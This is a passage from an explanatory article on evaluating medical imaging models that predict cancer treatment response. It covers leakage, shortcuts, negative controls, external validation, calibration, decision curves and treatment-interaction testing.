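Steps that do not use the outcomes, such as normalising brightness, usually leak much less. In the Parkinson's blood data, keeping the features that varied most across all 59 people did not inflate the AUC. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested different leaks on 2,047 datasets and found that fitting a scaling step on all the data changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Those datasets were tables of numbers, typically with about 1,900 rows, so the result may not apply to a few hundred scans. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) also disputes the textbook advice that preprocessing without the outcomes is safe before the data are split.

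*Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* lists harmonisation of the whole dataset as a recurrent form of leakage. The risk is greatest if developers ask ComBat to preserve differences related to the outcome, as they might preserve those related to cancer stage. Suppose a feature averages 12 in patients who respond and 10 in those who don't, and one scanner doubles the spread around each average. For patients scanned on that machine, ComBat halves the distance from their own group's average. A patient who responded and one who did not may both start with a value of 11, but their corrected values are 11.5 and 10.5, so the model can now tell them apart. A hospital could not calculate the corrected value for a new patient, because nobody would know the outcome yet.

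### Many models, one test set

A test set also loses its value when developers use it to choose between models. The breast MRI study by Panaite and colleagues, in which the best deep and radiomic models both scored about 0.67, shows how large this effect could be. For the deep embeddings alone, they describe seven combinations of inputs, five limits on the number of features and three types of classifier, which allows 105 versions. All the comparisons used the same 70 test patients.

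In a test set of that size, the AUC of a useless model has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The best of 20 unrelated useless models would score about 0.64 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.69. The versions in the study were related because they shared patients and features, so the true inflation must be smaller. But choosing the best of many useless models could still produce the study's best AUC of 0.672.

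The team also tuned the radiomics model properly, by cross-validation on the training patients. This version scored 0.639 on the test patients, but the team kept the earlier version, which had scored 0.670. They acknowledge that they used the test set as a shared benchmark for comparing models, not as a final confirmation.

Roth found similar inflation in the tabular datasets. Picking the model with the best test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Rerunning the same model from ten random starting points and reporting the best run raised it by 0.045. Many of the differences that serial imaging papers report between designs are no larger than these gains.

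### Recognising the hospital

The best-known shortcut comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34% of one system's images and about 1% of the other's, so sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third. It could also tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, since each one produces slightly different images.

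Kapoor and Narayanan also classify this case as leakage, because the test images did not represent the hospitals where people would want to use the model. Leakage and shortcuts can therefore overlap.

The same problem returned during the COVID-19 pandemic. As *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* recounts, DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes some of the cues such networks used, including the font of the text hospitals print on images, chest drains, and signs that staff had used a portable machine with the patient lying down, which they do mostly for very ill patients.

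In a cancer dataset from several hospitals, a network can predict outcomes by recognising which hospital's scanner produced the image. A specialist centre may treat more advanced disease than a local hospital, so patients scanned there would tend to have a worse outlook.

### Cues that reveal the treatment

Scans taken during treatment also show traces of the treatment itself. Many patients who need repeated chemotherapy have a port, a small device under the skin of the chest for delivering the drugs. Surgery can leave metal clips behind, and radiation can scar the lung. Each of these can predict the outcome without showing how the tumour is responding.

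Suppose 50 of 100 patients die within a year, and doctors give chemotherapy mainly to the fitter ones. Of the 50 who survive, 35 have a chemotherapy port, compared with 15 of the 50 who die. A rule that assigns high risk to anyone without a port has an AUC of 0.70. It would fail at a hospital that gives the same drugs through a vein in the arm. Even where the rule works, the oncologist learns nothing from it that they didn't already know when they ordered the chemotherapy.

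Changes caused by radiotherapy can be more misleading. If a tumour grows and becomes painful, doctors may irradiate it, and a later scan will show the scarring. A network trained to predict progression from that scan could learn to rely on the scarring, and so detect progression that doctors had already found. Excluding patients who have already progressed by the landmark largely prevents this.

Treatment is a legitimate input if the doctor would know it when making the prediction. Developers should then include it as an explicit input to the baseline model, so that the network doesn't appear better than the baseline just because it can detect the treatment in the image.

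*AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* names surgical clips and scanner noise as possible shortcuts but does not measure their effect. More direct evidence comes from an audit of Sybil, a network that predicts a person's future risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) found that the network often distinguished malignant from benign nodules much as a radiologist would, but was dangerously sensitive to clinically meaningless image artefacts. Its predictions also had a bias related to distance from the centre. Sybil predicts who will develop cancer, not who will respond to treatment, so these exact faults may not carry over to serial models.

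### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that a sound model should fail. If a model passes, it must be using something other than the intended signal.

The simplest test for leakage is to shuffle the outcomes at random among the patients and repeat the whole procedure. Without leakage, the average AUC should be 0.5. In the example with 1,000 random features, choosing features before the split would give an AUC of about 0.99 even on shuffled outcomes, which would reveal the leakage. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the outcomes in gene activity data in 2002 and still got an error rate of zero in one case.

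Shuffling the outcomes can miss a leak from feature selection if developers choose the features with the real outcomes and shuffle only before fitting the final model. To detect patients whose scans appear on both sides of a split, developers must give all of a patient's scans the same shuffled outcome. A network that recognises patients will then still have an AUC above 0.5. If each scan gets its own random outcome, recognising the patient no longer helps, and the AUC falls to 0.5 despite the leak. Shuffling also cannot detect a shortcut such as a port, because it breaks the link between the port and the outcome.

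Developers can also train a model on the background alone, with the tumour blacked out. A high AUC shows that the rest of the image predicts the outcome, but it does not distinguish real information about a patient's health, such as muscle loss on a chest CT, from irrelevant cues, such as the font of a text label. The blacked-out area can reveal the tumour's size, so covering every tumour with a box of the same dimensions is safer. If the AUC is low, the original network may still rely on misleading cues, because scanner noise is also present inside the tumour.

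A metadata-only model makes predictions from the hospital, scanner, slice thickness and scan dates, without the images. Sorting the chest X-rays by hospital was a model of this kind. Its AUC of 0.86 showed how well a network could score by recognising the hospital alone, but did not prove that the network did so. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) makes the same point about a network's internal features: a network must encode the scanner to use it as a shortcut, but may encode it without using it. Metadata also rarely record ports or clips, so a low score from a metadata-only model is some reassurance but does not rule out shortcuts based on them.

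Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner or hospital tests the network more directly. Ranking patients only by their hospital gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 within any one hospital. If a network scores 0.80 on the pooled data but 0.60 at each hospital, much of its accuracy came from telling the hospitals apart. However, the groups soon become very small. With ten patients who progress and 20 who don't, an AUC of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. This test also misses cues that vary between patients at the same hospital, such as ports.

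Different leaks need different checks. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package, combines a test that shuffles outcomes with searches for duplicate records, inputs that reveal the outcome, and outcomes that differ between batches of data. In its simulations with a real signal, the average AUC without leakage was 0.75. Putting the same people in both the training and test sets raised it by 0.089, and linking the batch to the outcome raised it by 0.093.

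### Saliency maps can look right when the model is wrong

Many papers include a saliency map, which colours each part of a scan by its influence on the prediction. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. If the map highlights a text label or the edge of the image, developers have good reason to suspect that the model relies on a misleading cue.

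A map that highlights the tumour is much weaker evidence. It shows where the network is sensitive but not what it has detected there, which could be texture, scanner noise or the tumour's size. The maps that Tak and colleagues made for childhood glioma highlighted the area around the tumour and the surgical cavity. The network could have been detecting regrowth or how the cavity changes with time since surgery.

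Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, which destroyed the networks' ability to classify anything. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed and still traced the object's outline, as an edge detector would. Other methods passed the test, including Grad-CAM, which is common in medical papers.

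In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on chest X-rays, randomising the network's weights to see whether its saliency maps changed. They also checked whether the maps highlighted the abnormality and whether they stayed the same when the network was retrained. Each of the eight saliency methods failed at least one test. Developers of serial models can randomise their own network's weights, and should distrust any map that barely changes.

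Editing the scan tests this more directly. If developers remove only a port from an image and the predicted risk changes, the network must be using the port. *RoentMod* (2025) applies this idea to chest X-rays, arguing that existing interpretability tools can identify shortcuts but cannot measure how much they affect performance. Sobieski and colleagues used edited CT scans to audit Sybil and had radiologists validate the method, since editing errors could also change the prediction. Sybil had already undergone extensive clinical validation when they found its faults.

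## Testing at other hospitals: accuracy, calibration and thresholds

A model with no leakage and no obvious shortcut can still fail at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Patients there may be sicker, the scanners may be older, the drugs newer or the outcome rarer. Statisticians call any such difference between development and use a distribution shift. Developers can measure the harm a shift does only by running the finished model on new patients, and the result depends heavily on which patients they pick.

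### From a random split to another country

| Test patients | What they still share with the training patients |
|---|---|
| A random share of the same dataset | Hospital, scanners, years, treatments and the people who outlined the tumours |
| Later patients at the same hospital | Hospital, local habits and usually most of the scanners |
| Patients at another hospital | National guidelines, approved drugs, and sometimes the city and university |
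| Patients in another country | Nothing that developers can take for granted |

Testing a network on a random split of its dataset mainly shows whether it has memorised its training patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against random splitting. It leaves too few patients for either training or testing in a small dataset, and in a very large one the two parts are so alike that the test adds almost nothing. The researchers repeatedly drew 200 patients from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, using 140 to fit a simple model of death within 28 days and 60 to test it. The test AUC varied widely between draws. A team can exploit this variation by splitting its data again until it likes the score.

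Collins and colleagues prefer to train on all patients and estimate the overoptimism by resampling, but they accept that deep networks may take too long to retrain hundreds of times. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022) reviewed 62 studies that developed cancer prediction models and found that randomly splitting the data was the most common method of internal testing, used in 25 of them.

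Testing on later patients is a little harder, since software, drugs and staff change over the years. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) still ranks it as weak validation. It does match one real situation, where a hospital builds a model from its own records and uses it on its next patients.

Strictly defined, external validation requires patients from another hospital, though some reviews also count later patients from the same one. Two hospitals can be very similar, as in the pancreatic and rectal cancer studies from Guangzhou, where both hospitals belonged to the same university. Testing in another country is more demanding because patients may have tumours of a different size or type, receive different drugs and be scanned on a different schedule.

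Developers with data from several hospitals can also test the model on each hospital in turn, after training it on the others. This gives a score for each hospital and shows where the model does badly. Collins and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model, developed with data from 74,944 patients, that was tested this way across nine regions of the UK. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, but the test didn't include other countries.

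Collins and colleagues also think journals are wrong to demand an external test with every new model, because this encourages teams to use whatever small dataset is available. They argue that a careful internal test may be enough at first if the development data are large and represent the intended patients. That is reasonable for a model built on tens of thousands of health records, but much harder to apply to serial imaging, where a cohort often has only a few hundred patients from one centre.

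### External validation and selective publication

Mussa and colleagues reviewed 102 serial imaging studies, nearly half of which concern the brain, mostly Alzheimer's disease. Only 24% of the 102 had any external validation. The reviewers consider the shortage of serial datasets perhaps the most important barrier to better models.

The serial model outperformed the single-scan model in all of the roughly 49 studies that compared them. This record is implausibly good, because even if serial models really were better and each study had a 90% chance of showing it, all 49 would do so less than 1% of the time. With small test sets, a few studies should have favored the single-scan model by chance.

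Some comparisons in which the serial model did worse probably went unreported. A team with such a result may tune the model until it does better, leave the comparison out of the paper or never publish. The review also excluded preprints and conference abstracts, which might have included some of the weaker results. Even when the serial model does better, the improvement can be tiny, and Mussa and colleagues note that studies did not consistently report its size or whether it was statistically significant.

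Other evidence is more mixed. *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 20 triple-negative breast cancer cohorts, found higher AUCs for models with serial data than for those with pre-treatment data alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two of the breast MRI studies described earlier, adding a scan lowered the AUC in at least one comparison. More scans probably help in some settings, but less reliably than the 49 out of 49 result implies.

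Collins and colleagues suspect that external tests, too, are published mostly when their results are favourable, because developers have little reason to publish a failure and outsiders cannot test a model that its owner keeps private.

### The MAMA-MIA challenge

A public contest avoids much of this, because the organisers hold the test data and publish every team's score. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report one for breast MRI in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*. Teams trained their models on scans from 1,506 patients at 25 American institutions. The organisers then ran the models on scans from 574 patients in Gdańsk in Poland, Kaunas in Lithuania and Barcelona in Spain, using 58 patients for practice runs and 516 for the final test. Each team could enter the final test only once, so it could not try many models on the test set and pick the best.

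The contest used only pre-treatment MRI, so it did not test serial models. It is still one of the clearest tests of how well imaging models predict treatment response in patients on another continent.

Twenty-one teams took part, and 14 predicted pCR. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The table shows the top three teams, the most accurate team and a baseline that drew random numbers.

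| Entry | Final rank | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pimed-lab | 1 | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.115 |
| FME | 2 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.212 |
| AI Strollers | 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 0.201 |
| Random numbers | 4 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.218 |
| PM | 13 | 0.558 | 0.570 | 0.387 |

Eleven of the 14 teams ranked below the random numbers. Only PM had a balanced accuracy significantly better than chance (p = 0.014), and that may be luck, because 14 independent models with no predictive ability would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one result this good.

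The winning model detected only 1% of the patients who had a pathological complete response (pCR). It won because half of the final score rewarded similar performance across groups defined by age, menopausal status and breast density. For each of these three characteristics, the organisers added the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst group to the same difference in false alarm rate. The average of the three sums was the subgroup gap. A model that predicts "no pCR" for almost everyone has a small gap because its sensitivity and false alarm rate are close to zero in every group. If the ranking had used accuracy alone, PM would have moved from 13th to first.

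Subgroup gaps are also hard to measure because some groups contained few patients with a pCR. Even the random numbers, which were unrelated to age or breast density, had a gap of 0.218 by chance. A gap of that size or smaller in a real model is therefore no evidence that the model is fair or unfair. Garrucho and colleagues did not analyse the pCR results by subgroup any further, because the models could barely predict pCR.

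A difference in outcome rates cannot explain the poor scores, because 29.5% of the American patients and 27.9% of the European patients had a pCR. The European scans were also clear enough for networks to outline the tumour, which was the contest's other task. The best team at outlining reached an average Dice score of 74%, but its AUC for predicting pCR was 0.50.

The most likely explanation is that a pre-treatment image contains little information about pCR. CoRe-WM scored only 0.58 from images alone within an American trial, even with two scans. The MAMA-MIA organisers also withheld receptor status at test time, and in the CoRe-WM study receptor status contributed more to accuracy than the images did. But the leaderboard has no scores for held-out American patients, so we can't tell how much accuracy the models lost on European patients. Garrucho and colleagues expect to improve on the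 result by adding clinical data and scans taken during treatment.

### How many test patients are enough

Even at a well-chosen hospital, a test can be too small to estimate accuracy precisely. In the pancreatic cancer study, the second hospital supplied 81 predictions, of which 25 preceded progression and 56 did not, and the AUC was 0.76. Matching each of the 25 with each of the 56 gives 1,400 pairs, but these are not independent. Each prediction that preceded progression appears in 56 pairs, so one badly ranked case can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wider than the 0.74 to 0.78 that 1,400 independent pairs would give.

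A standard formula from Hanley and McNeil allows for this. For an AUC of A, with n₁ patients who have the outcome and n₀ who do not, the squared standard error is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both rank above one without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one patient with the outcome ranks above two without it. The standard error is 0.062, and the interval runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.88. A value at the lower end would indicate a disappointing model, and one at the upper end an excellent model. The true interval is wider because the 81 predictions came from only 46 patients.

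A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because the number needed depends on the model and on what the researchers want to measure. Their example is a COVID-19 model with an expected AUC of 0.77 and an expected deterioration rate of 43%.

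| What the study should measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Of whom with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted outcomes | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

Testing calibration requires by far the most patients. In simulations for a different model, *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) found that 100 patients with the outcome gave an interval 0.09 wide for the AUC but 0.46 wide for the calibration slope. Doubling the number of outcomes narrowed the calibration interval only to 0.33. Among external tests of cancer networks that use serial scans, none that reports a pCR or progression rate comes near 408 outcomes, so good calibration would be hard to prove even if the networks had it.

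### Calibration when the outcome rate changes

Researchers usually describe calibration with two numbers, an intercept and a slope. Both come from an equation that relates the predicted probability p to the frequency o observed among patients with that prediction:

ln(o / (1 − o)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The intercept a, calculated with b held at 1, shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The slope b shows whether the predictions are too extreme, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.5 and no intercept, 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

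Overfitting usually pushes the calibration slope below 1. The MAMA-MIA models were overconfident in this way. The patients with AI Strollers' highest predictions had an average predicted pCR probability of 70%, but only 33% of them had a pCR. For FME, the figures were 59% and 38%.

A change in the outcome rate first affects the calibration intercept. For example, a model might be developed at a hospital where 30% of patients progress within a year and used at one where only 15% do. If the hospitals differ only in how common progression is, and not in how progressing and non-progressing patients look on scans, the AUC stays the same, but every predicted probability is too high at the second hospital. The odds of progression are 0.429 at the first hospital and 0.176 at the second, so multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 0.41 corrects them. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 29%, and one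 of 80% becomes 62%.

Developers can cause the same error by balancing their training data. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (2026) concerns low blood sodium in older people. In its training set, 20% of people were affected, compared with about 0.11% in the real population. The researchers had to shift the intercept so that the predictions fit the real population. Without that shift, someone with a true risk of 0.4% would have received a prediction of about 50%.

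The slope changes when the scores carry more or less information than before. A noisier scanner can blur the features that a network relies on, a shortcut may disappear, or a new drug may work on tumours that used to resist treatment. High-risk patients then do better than predicted and low-risk patients worse, which lowers the slope.

Recalibration estimates a new intercept, or a new intercept and slope, from local patients without changing the network's weights. It corrects the predicted probabilities but doesn't change how the model ranks patients. When *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths from lung disease on new patients, the calibration slope was 0.883. Updating the intercept and slope slightly reduced the prediction error and didn't change the AUC of 0.817.

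To recalibrate the model, the hospital needs enough patients with known outcomes. If 15 of 100 local patients progress, the true rate could be from about 9% to 23%, so the new intercept is uncertain too. Survival outcomes may take years to collect, and the treatment may have changed by then. Collins and colleagues mention a compromise in which the predictors' effects are estimated from all the data, but the underlying risk is taken from the most recent patients. Researchers should publish the unchanged model's performance first, and test the recalibrated model on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it.

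The AUC can fall at a new hospital even when the model's predictions are just as accurate, because it also depends on how much risk varies between patients. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives every patient the correct risk would have an AUC of 0.74 at a hospital where half of the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. At a second hospital, where half have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk, the same model could again give every patient the correct risk, but its AUC would be 0.56. The outcome rate is 30% at both hospitals, but patients at the second are harder to rank because their risks are closer together. Researchers therefore need to compare the spread of patients at the two sites before concluding from a lower AUC that the model has got worse.

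Good calibration overall can also hide errors within subgroups. In the CoRe-WM data, 34% of patients had a pCR. A model that gave every patient a 34% chance would have a perfect calibration intercept, but it would overestimate the chance for patients with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer, of whom 18% had a pCR, and underestimate it for those with HER2-positive cancer, of whom 47% did. Collins and colleagues recommend checking performance in subgroups for this reason, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity, provided the subgroups are large enough.

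### Net benefit and the choice of threshold

Neither the AUC nor calibration shows whether a doctor should act on a prediction. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and net benefit puts this into the calculation. The statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method, called decision curve analysis, in 2006. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* (2025) likens net benefit to profit, with correct alarms as income and false alarms as costs:

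net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP is the number of false alarms and N is the number of patients. The threshold p_t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would switch drugs at a 20% risk of non-response accepts four unnecessary switches to catch one non-responder, so each false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a correct alarm does good.

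If 300 of 1,000 patients on a drug will not respond, a model that flags non-responders with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity would identify 210 of them and miss 90. It would also flag 175 of the 700 responders. If doctors switched all 385 flagged patients to another drug, 175 would leave a treatment that was working.

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients of following the rule and of switching everyone. Switching nobody always scores 0.

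| Threshold | Unnecessary switches accepted per non-responder caught | Follow the rule | Switch everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 191 | 222 |
| 20% | 4 | 166 | 125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 135 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 35 | −400 |
| 60% | 0.7 | −53 | −750 |

The rule is the best of the three choices at thresholds between about 15% and 55%. These limits are the proportions of non-responders among the patients the model does not flag (90 of 615, or 15%) and among those it does (210 of 385, or 55%). Outside this range, the model doesn't change a doctor's decisions. A doctor who would switch patients at a risk below 15% should switch all of them, including those not flagged, and one who requires a risk above 55% should switch none.

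The right threshold is a medical judgment that depends on the alternative treatment. It is low if a second drug works about as well and has mild side effects, and high if the alternative is toxic or barely works. In the 2025 group, cancer progressed after 42% of the pancreatic cancer model's alarms and 11% of visits without an alarm, so the alarms would help only at thresholds between those two figures. Few second treatments work well against this cancer, so many oncologists would probably want more certainty than 42% before switching.

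The range of thresholds at which the rule is useful also depends on the outcome rate. At a hospital where only 150 of 1,000 patients fail to respond, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity catches 105 of them and wrongly flags about 213 responders. There, the rule helps only at thresholds between about 7% and 33%. A doctor with a threshold of 40% would benefit from using the rule at the first hospital but do harm by using it at the second.

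A full decision curve repeats this calculation across a range of thresholds, each time flagging the patients whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold. Poor calibration then harms patients directly. In the earlier example, where the progression rate fell from 30% to 15%, a doctor acting on an uncorrected prediction of 40% would be treating someone whose real risk was 22%. For a fair comparison, the curve should also include a model built from tumour size and clinical data, because it is easy to do better than switching everyone or switching nobody. The calculation also assumes that switching helps the non-responders, which a prediction study can't show.

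### Confirming that an oesophageal tumour has gone

Missing a tumour is a serious error in oesophageal cancer, because a patient who seems to have a pCR after drugs or radiation may consider surveillance instead of a major operation. CT is poor at confirming a pCR, because scar tissue and inflammation can remain visible after the cancer has died. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 33 studies of models meant to identify pCR more accurately. Some models used only pre-treatment scans, and others measured change between scans. Most relied on radiomics and older machine learning methods instead of deep networks.

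The brackets in the table are 95% prediction intervals. They give the range in which the true performance in a similar new study should fall, whereas confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average.

| | Internal tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 27 | 16 |
| Patients | 1,891 | 777 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity for pCR | 77% (57–89%) | 73% (34–93%) |
| Specificity | 82% (60–93%) | 83% (36–98%) |

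The small fall in the averages is limited evidence that the models work at other hospitals. Li and colleagues counted testing on later patients from the same hospital as external validation, and the external datasets were small, with 27 to 81 patients and 4 to 31 pCRs each. The reviewers also took the best model from each paper, and they rated 12 of the 33 studies at high risk of bias in validation.

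The intervals are more informative. A false positive here is a patient whom the model declares clear of cancer when some remains. At a specificity of 83%, the model makes this error in 17% of the patients who still have cancer. At the lowest specificity in the external range, it would do so in 64% of them. A hospital adopting such a model could not know in advance which error rate to expect.

Two of the external results seem to reflect a failure of the cut-off as much as of the model. In one study, sensitivity fell from 77% in the internal test to 11% in the external one, while specificity rose from 84% to 98%. Another model had an external sensitivity of 82% but a specificity of only 32%. These results would be expected if scores drifted down or up at a new hospital while the cut-off stayed the same. CoRe-WM lost sensitivity in I-SPY1 in the same way, although its AUC held up. Recalibration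 might make some of these models usable, but the hospital would first need to collect enough outcomes from its own patients.

Li and colleagues conclude that doctors should not rely on such models alone to decide who can skip surgery. At a pCR rate of 34%, close to the median in their datasets, about 31% of the patients whom an average model classified as clear of cancer would still have it.

That figure would probably be worse elsewhere. Thirty-two of the 33 studies came from China and one from Japan, and nearly all their patients had squamous cell carcinoma. Li and colleagues put the pCR rate at 43% to 49% in squamous cell carcinoma, but at 23% in adenocarcinoma, the more common type in the United States and much of western Europe. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 44% of the adenocarcinoma patients classified as cancer-free would still have cancer.

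## From predicting outcome to choosing treatment

A model can be accurate and well calibrated at every hospital and still not help an oncologist choose a treatment, because it estimates how patients fare on the treatment they received. To choose between two drugs, the oncologist needs to know how the same patient would fare on each.

### Prognostic and predictive markers

A prognostic marker is a measurement that predicts outcome whatever the treatment. A predictive marker identifies patients who gain more from one treatment than from another. The names are easy to confuse because a model that makes predictions usually produces a prognostic marker.

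Suppose a network divides patients into two groups with these one-year survival rates:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Gain from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Low score | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The score is strongly prognostic, since high-score patients are 40 percentage points more likely to survive on either drug. But it doesn't help in choosing a drug, because A is better by 10 points in both groups. An oncologist who moved low-score patients from A to B because their outlook was poor would lower their chance of survival from 40% to 30%.

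Now suppose that low-score patients have 30% survival on A and 40% on B, while the high-score rates stay the same. The score is then predictive. If the two groups are the same size, giving A to high-score patients and B to the rest results in 60% survival overall, compared with 55% if everyone takes A or everyone takes B.

A score can also be predictive without changing the choice of treatment. If treatment A adds 5 points in one group and 20 in the other, both groups should take it unless its side effects outweigh a 5-point gain.

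### Why one treatment group cannot show which drug is better

If everyone in a study took A, the researchers would see survival of 80% and 40% and learn nothing about B. The same data would fit any of these possibilities:

| Survival on B, high score | Survival on B, low score | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | A for everyone |
| 90% | 50% | B for everyone |
| 70% | 50% | A for high scores, B for low scores |
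| 90% | 30% | B for high scores, A for low scores |

Testing the score on more patients taking A cannot separate these, however many hospitals take part. Net benefit calculations have the same gap.

Hospital records often include patients on each drug, but doctors chose who got which. Suppose 80% of fit patients and 40% of frail patients survive on either drug. If 80 of 100 patients on A are fit, compared with 20 of 100 on B, survival is 72% on A and 48% on B, even though the drugs are equally good. Researchers can adjust for fitness if the records include it, but doctors also choose drugs for reasons they don't record.

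*A foundation model for predicting outcomes* describes a breast cancer model that uses biopsy slides and clinical data. Among patients without a pathological complete response whom the model rated as high or medium risk, disease-free survival differed depending on whether they had intensive, standard or no further chemotherapy. The paper suggests that the model can identify patients who may benefit from intensive chemotherapy. Unless patients were randomly assigned to these treatments, though, the difference in survival may be due as much to differences between the groups of patients as to the drugs.

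The same problem applies to models that recommend a regimen. *Exploring personalized neoadjuvant therapy selection strategies* used Dutch and American records from 2000 to 2020 to recommend regimens. Doctors generally choose breast cancer regimens by stage and subtype, so such records may contain few similar patients who received different regimens.

### Testing for an interaction in randomised data

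Random assignment solves this problem because it makes the treatment groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can calculate the score from scans taken before randomisation, then test whether the gain from A depends on it. Statisticians call this a treatment-by-marker interaction. A simple model is:

survival = a + b × score + c × drug + d × score × drug

The score is coded as 1 if high and 0 if low, and the drug as 1 for A and 0 for B. In the first table above, a = 0.30, b = 0.40, c = 0.10 and d = 0. In the version where low-score patients do better on B, a = 0.40, b = 0.30, c = −0.10 and d = 0.20. The size of b shows how prognostic the score is among patients on B, but only d shows whether it is predictive.

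The correct test compares the gain from A between the high-score and low-score groups. A common mistake is to test each group separately. Suppose a trial has 150 patients for each combination of drug and score, and its results match the first table exactly. The gain is 10 points in both groups, so the difference between the gains is 0, with a 95% interval from about −14 to 14 points. But when each group is tested separately, the gain is statistically significant in the high-score group (p = 0.04) and not in the low-score group (p = 0.07), so researchers could easily conclude that only high-score patients benefit.

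Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in how much the two groups gain from treatment, requires a large trial. With survival rates like these, a trial of about 640 patients has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 percentage points. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups' gains, a trial needs four times as many patients, or about 2,600.

Whether the treatment effect differs between the score groups also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the first table, the absolute gains are equal. But if death rates are constant through the year, the hazard ratio for A against B is 0.63 in the high-score group and 0.76 in the low-score group, so a large enough trial would find an interaction in a Cox model. The absolute gain is more useful for choosing a drug because doctors weigh extra survival against side effects.

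Serial scans add a further difficulty, because a scan taken during treatment partly reflects that treatment. Suppose 100 patients receive drug A and another 100 receive drug B, and the drugs are equally good. In each group, half the patients have an 80% chance of survival and half have a 40% chance. On B, only the 50 patients with the better outlook get good scores. On A, 30 patients with the worse outlook also get good scores, because the drug shrinks their tumours without lengthening their lives. Among patients with good scores, survival is then 65% on A and 80% on B, so A looks worse even though overall survival is 60% on both drugs.

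The remedy is to give all patients the same treatment until the landmark and then, after the scan, randomise them to their next treatment.

### When a harmful model still looks accurate

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a poor predicted outcome makes it seem futile. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this can harm patients while the model's AUC stays the same or even rises. The patients do badly, as predicted, partly because doctors withheld treatment.

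Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients most likely to benefit.

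In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without. If everyone has radiotherapy, 120 patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 100 survive and the AUC is 0.70. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, even though 20 more patients had died.

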